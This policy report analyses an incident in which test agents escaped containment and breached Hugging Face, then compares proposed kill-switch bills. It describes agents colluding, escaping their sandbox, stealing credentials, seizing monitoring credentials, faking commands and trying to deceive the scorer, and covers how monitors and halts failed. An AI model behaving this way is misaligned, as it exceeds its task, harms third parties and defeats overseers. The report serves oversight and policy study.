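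OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to see the models' full capabilities. It relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

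Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found an improvised message board inside an internal software package service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in the package service and entered Hugging Face's systems using credentials that people had left exposed online and weaknesses in the systems themselves.

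No person directed the agents' work. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the other agents. Other coordinators became more active as the attack grew, so cutting off the busiest one would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

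OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had apparently never implemented such a check.

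The explanation from Wijk and colleagues has stronger support because they had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Their explanation also affects how to prevent a repeat, since taking the solutions off Hugging Face would not have helped much if the agents wanted to deceive the scorer.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack anyway.

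### The warnings OpenAI had

The message board began in May, during training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs or failed to act on them.

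A better opportunity came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the internal network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

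The agents continued for another week and overloaded the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had taken over the service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had used. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the internet again and built a new message board "through a completely different mechanism", according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

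OpenAI had repaired the service but had not dealt with the behaviour that broke it. Some of the agents that returned on 7 July ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. Like the operators at La Porte, the staff had a warning and a familiar explanation for it, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the agents' communication was.

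### Who stopped the attack, and who traced it

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they halted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's monitoring flagged activity from an ExploitGym test | Nothing |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service | The service, until a rebuilt version came online on 6 July; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected an intruder in its systems | The intruder's access to Hugging Face |
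| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the package service | The ExploitGym tests then running |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face found the same stolen credentials in their separate investigations | All ExploitGym tests and most of the test environment's outside connections |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI found further copies of the research model and related models | The whole family of models |

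Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous system of agents, but the company could not identify the model behind it. Hugging Face had spotted the intrusion with help from AI models that sort through security data. The company's later forensic timeline covers 17,613 recorded actions. Once the agents could run their own commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, they took less than thirteen hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

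Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender studying attack code from an attacker writing it. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. The agents' model, meanwhile, was running without some of its usual restrictions. This experience supports the complaint defenders made when the government took Mythos 5 offline, because it shows that a control meant to hinder attackers can also slow down the people responding to them.

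Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, but that may not be the only reason the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including all the central coordinators they had identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July. They could not explain why. The cutoff may therefore have affected far fewer agents than had originally gained access.

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. An alert from its monitoring two days later led to that discovery. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack when the responders told it about them. It had also seen the domain name of OpenAI's package service during its own investigation.

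OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended it. It told the public the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Until then, Hugging Face had seen the damage but could not switch off the agents, while OpenAI, which could, did not know about the damage they had done outside the company. Neither company could explain the attack until they compared their findings.

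The agents had also taken over a machine that a customer rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and they launched parts of the attack from it. They stored stolen credentials in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. The owner of each system could have cut off the agents' access to it, but none of the owners could see the whole operation.

### Where a halt would have worked

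Blocking access to Hugging Face's servers could halt the intrusion but not the agents themselves. After losing access on 13 July, agents remained active inside OpenAI's test environment. Stopping an agent also leaves in place anything it has stored that later agents can use. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found digital keys that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator control.

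OpenAI closed the package service on 5 July, but agents got round the repair within three days. Halting the tests was the most promising option, because it would have stopped the agents wherever their commands were going. OpenAI could have halted the tests on 27 June, or kept them off after 5 July, without anyone else's agreement, because it owned the computers and the models.

On 19 July, an alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also broke out of their container and into the machine running it. As with the Triton malware, an intruder that controls a monitoring tool may be able to prevent the next warning.

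Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80 percent. Where someone could in principle have stopped an agentic system but did not, they usually lacked the technical means. OpenAI's failure on 27 June does not fit that pattern well, because the company had the authority to stop the test and almost certainly the means, but its staff misjudged how serious the activity was. A law requiring OpenAI to have an off-switch would not have changed that decision, though a rule on when staff must use it might have.

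### What a public authority could have added

A government could have done very little during the attack. The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on Monday. During those two days, nobody knew which company to order to stop the agents. An official could have told Hugging Face to disconnect its servers, but Hugging Face already had strong reasons to protect itself without an order.

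A government could have ordered every frontier developer to suspend cyber tests until someone found the source of the attack. The order might have stopped the agents, but it would also have halted much work unrelated to the original failure, as the deepwater drilling moratorium did.

An authority could more realistically have intervened in the week after the intrusion. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and only a few companies could have trained a model capable of it. An authority that could send the victim's evidence to all of them and require a quick answer might have reached OpenAI before 19 July. That would have been too late to spare Hugging Face, but it could have prevented some of the later damage inside OpenAI. This approach would work only if developers could search their own records quickly. It would also fail if the attacker were using an open-weight model on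 private computers, which Hugging Face still thought possible on 16 July.

An authority could have done the most between 5 and 11 July. If the law had required OpenAI to report that its agents had taken control of an internal system, and to show before restarting that they could not do it again, an outside reviewer would have had six days before the attack on Hugging Face to ask why the agents were communicating. The reviewer would have depended on OpenAI's description of the event, and OpenAI's own leaders had not understood the communication. But a reviewer with no test to finish might have been more willing to prevent a restart.

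After the attack, OpenAI invited outside investigators. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at its offices for a total of six days between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The outside investigation therefore cannot confirm OpenAI's account of why people failed to stop the agents, although it produced a good deal of information about the agents themselves.

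The agents had also interfered with some of the evidence by faking commands, which appeared in at least 96 of the records, about 7 percent, although the cases found were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the logs correctly recorded what a tampered tool had returned, but a person or program relying on such an entry would still be misled about what the agent had done. Wijk and colleagues note that the steps for setting up the deception remained visible, so an overseer would have had to check the full record to find them.

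The investigators also had to give much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, because people could not have read more than a thousand very long records in six days. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out deception. Any public investigator would face the same problem.

METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting them in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* proposed compulsory investigations above a set level of severity, with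 access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board. If investigations were compulsory, investigators would not need to keep the company's goodwill.

### A containment failure inside one firm

The attack soon prompted the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, and critics of the bill argued that lawmakers were reading too much into one incident. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a system "was directed to do something, and then did it", finding security flaws along the way. He accepted that the breach raised real security concerns and that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems. But he thought it very unlikely that the government could use a mandatory kill switch quickly enough to solve such problems. He also warned that companies might do no more than the law required.

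In a related argument, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar security lessons from the attack, such as isolating machines that run untrusted code and giving programs short-lived credentials with few permissions. On this reading, OpenAI failed to contain a dangerous experiment, and the remedy is better containment.

Much of the evidence supports this. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could have stopped them without an outside oversight layer. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for the package service, an ordinary security weakness. After the attack, the company tested its usual product safeguards and found they would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, but it is plausible that models with fewer safeguards behave worse.

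Thierer's description of the agents is less convincing. He was speaking in late July, before the detailed reports came out. The test's instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, and nobody directed the agents to communicate or attack another company. Their reasoning shows they understood this limit, but they disobeyed it.

A failure inside one firm can also affect others. A refinery explosion starts as one company's containment failure, and governments regulate refineries because the neighbours cannot. Similarly, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Thierer is probably right that a government kill switch would have come too late on the weekend of 11 July, but his argument is weaker against reporting duties or conditions for restarting a test.

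The threat of prosecution is another possible form of outside pressure. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why OpenAI faced no charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment by a student, Robert Morris, that spread across the early internet and led to his conviction under that act. Intent is one likely difference, since Morris deliberately released his program onto other people's computers, while OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

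The damage was also smaller than the agents' access might suggest. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier, reported that the only customer content they had reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests. It found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. But the agents had taken code and credentials from its internal systems, and with a different aim they could have done far more harm.

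### How OpenAI halted its own models

OpenAI widened its halt in stages. It stopped the running ExploitGym tests on 19 July and blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July it found one more copy running. Even with full access to its own computers, OpenAI needed ten days to find every copy. An outside authority would have found this even harder without an up-to-date list of what was running and where.

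OpenAI made these decisions itself. Its teams reported to senior executives throughout, but the company does not identify who ordered each shutdown. It restarts work case by case, with environment and network restrictions, monitoring and review. It has not published a test that a model must pass before OpenAI restarts it, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding these conditions are.

OpenAI has changed the rule that failed on 27 June. Automated monitors now read the models' written reasoning and actions during training and testing, and a severe alert pages staff at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within thirty minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

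Under this rule, responders now need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it, as they did in June. On 19 July, a pause thirty minutes after the alert would have come about two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule will cause some wrongful halts, but these should do little harm compared with the withdrawal of Fable, because no customer depends on an internal test. They will mainly delay research at the company that chose to take the risk.

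OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after it understood the attack. The estimate also doesn't show that staff would have stopped the agents. In June, two weeks before the attack, staff received an alert and let the test run.

OpenAI is also writing a protocol on who may pause a model, isolate a system or approve its return. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, reviews the repairs, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Both bodies may well be stricter than the on-call staff were, but both belong to OpenAI.

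Days after the company disclosed the attack, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan. Perez points out that such proposals concern how fast companies develop new capabilities and do not cover how to stop a system already running. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June could have made a difference only if they had seen the security alert and had either the power to stop the test or a way to reach someone with that power.

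## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill, H.R. 9917, would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu's office says in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems caused by the attack and by the Fable episode, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The bill's wording only weakly supports this claim, mainly because of how it defines the companies and incidents it covers.

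### Which systems the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue. The bill exempts anyone who operates or supplies a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

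The revenue condition is ambiguous. If "such technology" means a single model, every new model is exempt because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5, released in June 2026, would have been exempt until at least January 2027. If the phrase means all of a company's systems above the $100 million threshold, a large developer's new model is covered from its first day. The sponsors presumably intended the broader meaning, since they cite Fable as a reason for the bill.

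Homeland Security could settle the matter by rule. The bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department must consider the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how their developers make the weights available. Yearly updates would also help keep the $100 million threshold current. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly powerful models.

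### Duties before an emergency

The department would also have 90 days to issue rules on shutdown. Each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The sponsors' press release also lists throttling (slowing a model or limiting access to it). The bill itself would only require the department to consider mandating throttling and other graduated measures, such as disabling a single capability or moving the operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version.

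The department would have 180 days to publish voluntary technical standards for shutting down a model. Companies could therefore face binding rules three months before the department published guidance on how to meet them.

A company would have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
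- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a simulated attack on a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

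Only the item on deaths and economic damage requires any harm. The bill's examples of lost control are serious, such as a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or obtaining its own weights, but the general definition is broader than these examples. A customer's coding agent might meet it by pursuing the wrong goal in an ordinary office task. This breadth lets officials act on an early sign of trouble, before anyone is hurt, but it also gives them a great deal of discretion over which small failures to treat as emergencies.

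Concealment is also a difficult trigger because the bill can only require a company to report concealment it notices, and the most successful concealment would go unnoticed. FindLaw asked how anyone would know if models became really good at hiding their capabilities.

### The emergency order

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither could veto the order, but it would still get more review than the Fable directive, which no other department examined before it went out.

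The order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, and the company would carry it out. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them, and confirm that it had obeyed the order. The department would then check compliance, by audit or on-site inspection if necessary.

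The bill sets no standard of proof for the secretary's determination. It requires a report to Congress explaining the decision, but gives no deadline and does not require the department to publish its reasons. It also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Outsiders could have as much trouble judging the evidence for an order as they had with Fable.

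The secretary could act only after an incident had occurred, not on a forecast, however well supported. Some supporters describe the bill differently. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in the sponsors' press release that it empowers the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill's text mentions credible risk only in describing the graduated measures that companies might have to be ready to use.

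An order under H.R. 9917 would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside. Emergency measures under the 2010 "internet kill switch" bill would have lapsed after 30 days unless officials renewed them.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to keep obeying the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. This improves on the 2010 bill, which had no comparable review of emergency measures, but the new bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Only the company under the order could petition, so a customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the loss of Fable, would need some other legal basis for a challenge.

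The bill also sets no conditions for a restart. A company would have 48 hours to seek reconsideration, and the bill provides no other procedure for asking the department to lift the order. A company that needed two weeks to repair a model would miss that deadline. The department could still lift the order, but it would not have to name the repairs it wanted or test them by a certain date.

After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the department could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal a year's revenue from covered systems for a company earning the minimum $500 million. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from those systems would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order would probably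 matter more to such a company than the fines.

An exception for technical defects could weaken the whole scheme. A violation caused by such a defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late form or a faulty log, but if a company's off-switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty.

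### Whether an order could have stopped the Hugging Face attack

The attack came from a test, and nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased research model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) compares these facts with the bill's exclusion of structured testing and its focus on systems offered to others. Homeland Security would have had to overcome both obstacles to issue an order.

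The testing exclusion is probably the easier one. It exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a federal emergency, and that purpose does not extend to a break-in at another company. Hugging Face was not part of the test, and its servers were not a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on test tasks in an ongoing test, and that Congress had excluded "other structured testing" without limiting where its effects might occur.

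It is less clear whether the bill would have covered the research model. If a company is covered only when it has offered the model in question to others and earned money from it, the research model meets neither condition. If selling other systems of the same size is enough, OpenAI is a covered company and its unreleased models are covered too, because the definition of a covered system does not mention release. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, also took part. But GPT-5.6 Sol had no revenue from the previous year, and stopping it alone would have left most of the agents running.

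The government might have won both arguments in court months later. But the bill allows an order only against the company responsible for the incident, and over the weekend of 11 July nobody knew which company that was.

The reporting deadline would also have come too late. Even if OpenAI had recognised the 27 June alert as a covered incident, its report would not have been due until 12 July, the day after agents began taking confidential data from Hugging Face. Counting from 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over its package service, the report would have been due on 20 July. If the bill applied, it could have helped most afterwards, because a federal audit might have found the last running copy of the research model before OpenAI did on 29 July.

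The bill fits the Fable case even less well. Amazon's researchers got around the model's safeguards, presumably in structured testing, and nobody reported any deaths, major damage or resistance to shutdown. An official could claim that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but then almost every jailbreak would count as a loss of control. Without such a broad reading, Homeland Security could not have used the bill to order Fable offline. The Commerce Department could still have tried to do so under export law, which the bill does not change.

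Homeland Security could write a rule that clearly covered unreleased models, but only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident to state that testing ends when a system breaks out of its test environment.

### Objections to a federal shutdown order

Better drafting would not resolve every objection. An AI agent has no single off switch, because its model may run in several data centres while the program that gives the agent its tasks runs on a customer's server and another company stores its files.

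Halting a model can still stop most commercial agents, as the withdrawal of Fable showed, because an agent that calls a hosted model stops working when the developer cuts off access. The objection is much stronger for copies outside the developer's control. The bill treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control, but an order to the developer could not recall a copy that had reached someone else's computer.

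The same problem is unavoidable for models with published weights. Under the bill, Homeland Security would consider how developers make weights available, but the bill does not specify what a company must do about copies others have downloaded. Requiring the company to be able to stop every copy would amount to banning it from publishing the weights of its largest models, but without that requirement, the copies would keep running in an emergency.

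Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that companies doing only what the law required would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a reasonable worry about the voluntary standards, which a company could adopt to give itself an easy defence if an accident happened. But the worry holds only if competition would otherwise produce something better. In June 2026, when OpenAI was free to compete on safety, its staff let a test continue after an alert.

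Supporters reply that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models, as Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, pointed out in the press release. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which also backs the bill, compared the tools to brakes and predicted that developers with good controls would release products faster and win more customers. If he is right, many developers will build the controls without a law, and the law will matter mainly for those who don't.

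The press release also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is stronger evidence of support for the off-switch than of support for letting the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it.

Thierer thought the government's power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. The Fable case lends some weight to this view, since the government acted against a company it was already fighting in court and published no technical evidence. H.R. 9917 would give a future secretary a wide list of triggers and set no standard of proof. An order could also require a company to suspend accounts the secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service. Officials could use that power against particular users only after an incident,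 but the bill would give those users no right of appeal.

Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process". Compared with the Fable directive, the bill would add consultation, a proportionality requirement, a report to Congress and a defined route to court. These limits are useful, but they would apply only when officials choose to use the new power, and an administration could avoid them by returning to export controls.

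Reason also compared the bill to American drone regulation, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork had held back a commercial drone industry. The comparison is weak because H.R. 9917 does not require approval before a model is released. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a more immediate risk, that businesses could suddenly lose a model they depend on.

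The eighteen days without Fable showed that losing a model is a real risk. The bill's best protection is that dependent operations could move to an older model. Homeland Security must consider both requiring companies to prepare for this and the danger that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it need not act on either. An order from the secretary must be proportionate to the incident, but that requirement does not mention harm to users. A hospital or power company could lose a model overnight, with notice only "to the extent practicable" and no compensation. It could protect itself by keeping a tested substitute, though small customers may find that expensive.

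### Three other bills

The other bills introduced in the summer and autumn of 2026 put the decision to halt in different hands.

| Bill | Who would decide to halt | What would justify the halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security, by an order to the company | A covered incident that has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, by an order to the developer | An imminent catastrophic risk |
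| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgment |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation on whose network an agent is running | That organisation's own limits on agents |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the closest rival. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would license the auditors. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination.

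The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later training of the same model. Because the threshold is set in operations rather than dollars, it would cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

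The FRONTIER Act's order power covers internal use, so it could have reached OpenAI's research model if the model was above the threshold. An order could also have come before any harm, but the Commerce Department would first have had to find that a catastrophe was impending. On 27 June or 5 July, the evidence was a group of test agents exchanging messages and taking over a software service. Even the attack itself caused far less than $1 billion in known damage. The FRONTIER Act thus covers the relevant models, but its trigger would probably have been met too late. The Kill Switch Act has a much lower trigger but may not cover those models.

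An order based on a forecast also requires people who can make the forecast. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would carry it out. A weak office might miss a dangerous model or have to rely on another company's warning.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

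Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. Paul's example is a weaker objection to H.R. 9917, whose thresholds exclude most specialised software, though a medical product built on a large model would still stop working if that model were shut down. Kennedy's approach removes the danger of a political shutdown order, but it would not have changed OpenAI's decision on 27 June.

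The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns the networks that agents enter. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards to help organisations list every agent on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor its behaviour and revoke its access at any time (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Common Dreams calls the standards voluntary, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to apply the safeguards when they buy and use agents.

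This approach suits a network with many owners, since a company can remove an agent from its own systems without the developer's cooperation. Hugging Face did this on 13 July. Verified identities might also have shortened the week it took to trace the attack to OpenAI. But agents that break in with stolen credentials will not identify themselves honestly, so the standards would help mainly by letting a network refuse any agent it could not identify. Some of the bill's corporate supporters have a commercial interest in the standards. Infoblox, which sells security products for the domain name system, praised the bill for favouring standards built on that system.

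### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the four bills had become law by early December. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* (2026) lists at least eleven co-sponsors as of 5 October, two of them Republicans. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. Nine days later House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

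The midterm elections improved Lieu's chances in that new Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at least 56 to 44 in the Senate. President Trump could still veto a bill. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate to override him. Some Republicans are interested, and Moran now co-chairs a new AI safety caucus with more than two dozen House members. The caucus plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress, but it has no authority to stop an AI system.

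The FRONTIER Act was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its sponsors increasingly disagreed about overriding state laws. The original bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers, such as audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended this as a way to prevent a patchwork of rules. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no bill text had followed, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

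Lieu would likewise reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so shutdown powers could end up in a larger package. Congress would then have to choose between Homeland Security and Commerce, or explain how both could issue orders against the same model. The package might also set off a dispute between committees. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

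Kennedy's bill remained stalled after Paul's objection, and Kennedy will be in the minority from January. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring still listed the Stop Rogue AI Act among the cybersecurity proposals for the new Congress. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) listed a kill-switch requirement among the ideas under discussion, but found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones, and Trump remained hostile to anything that might slow the industry.

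## California's shutdown plans and outside auditors

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement for AI models in 2024, two years before the federal bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, he asked state agencies how California could require a kill switch. The agencies' plan, published in November, would let the state order an emergency shutdown and place outside auditors in AI companies. Such auditors can see much of what a company does but usually have no power to halt it.

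### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to maintain the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and switching off the model and any modified versions, but only those the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to set out in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

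Under *SB 1047*, no state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked the court for an injunction. From January 2026, the bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance.

Early versions of the bill were less clear about how the shutdown duty applied to copies of open models, whose weights anyone can download. After open-source developers raised fears that nobody could lawfully publish a large model, Wiener amended the bill to limit the duty to models under the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still objected, arguing in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker might turn it off.

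The bill dealt with downloaded copies mainly by barring developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For an open model, this rule would have been stricter than the shutdown duty, because the developer would have had to judge the risk correctly before publishing a model it could never recall.

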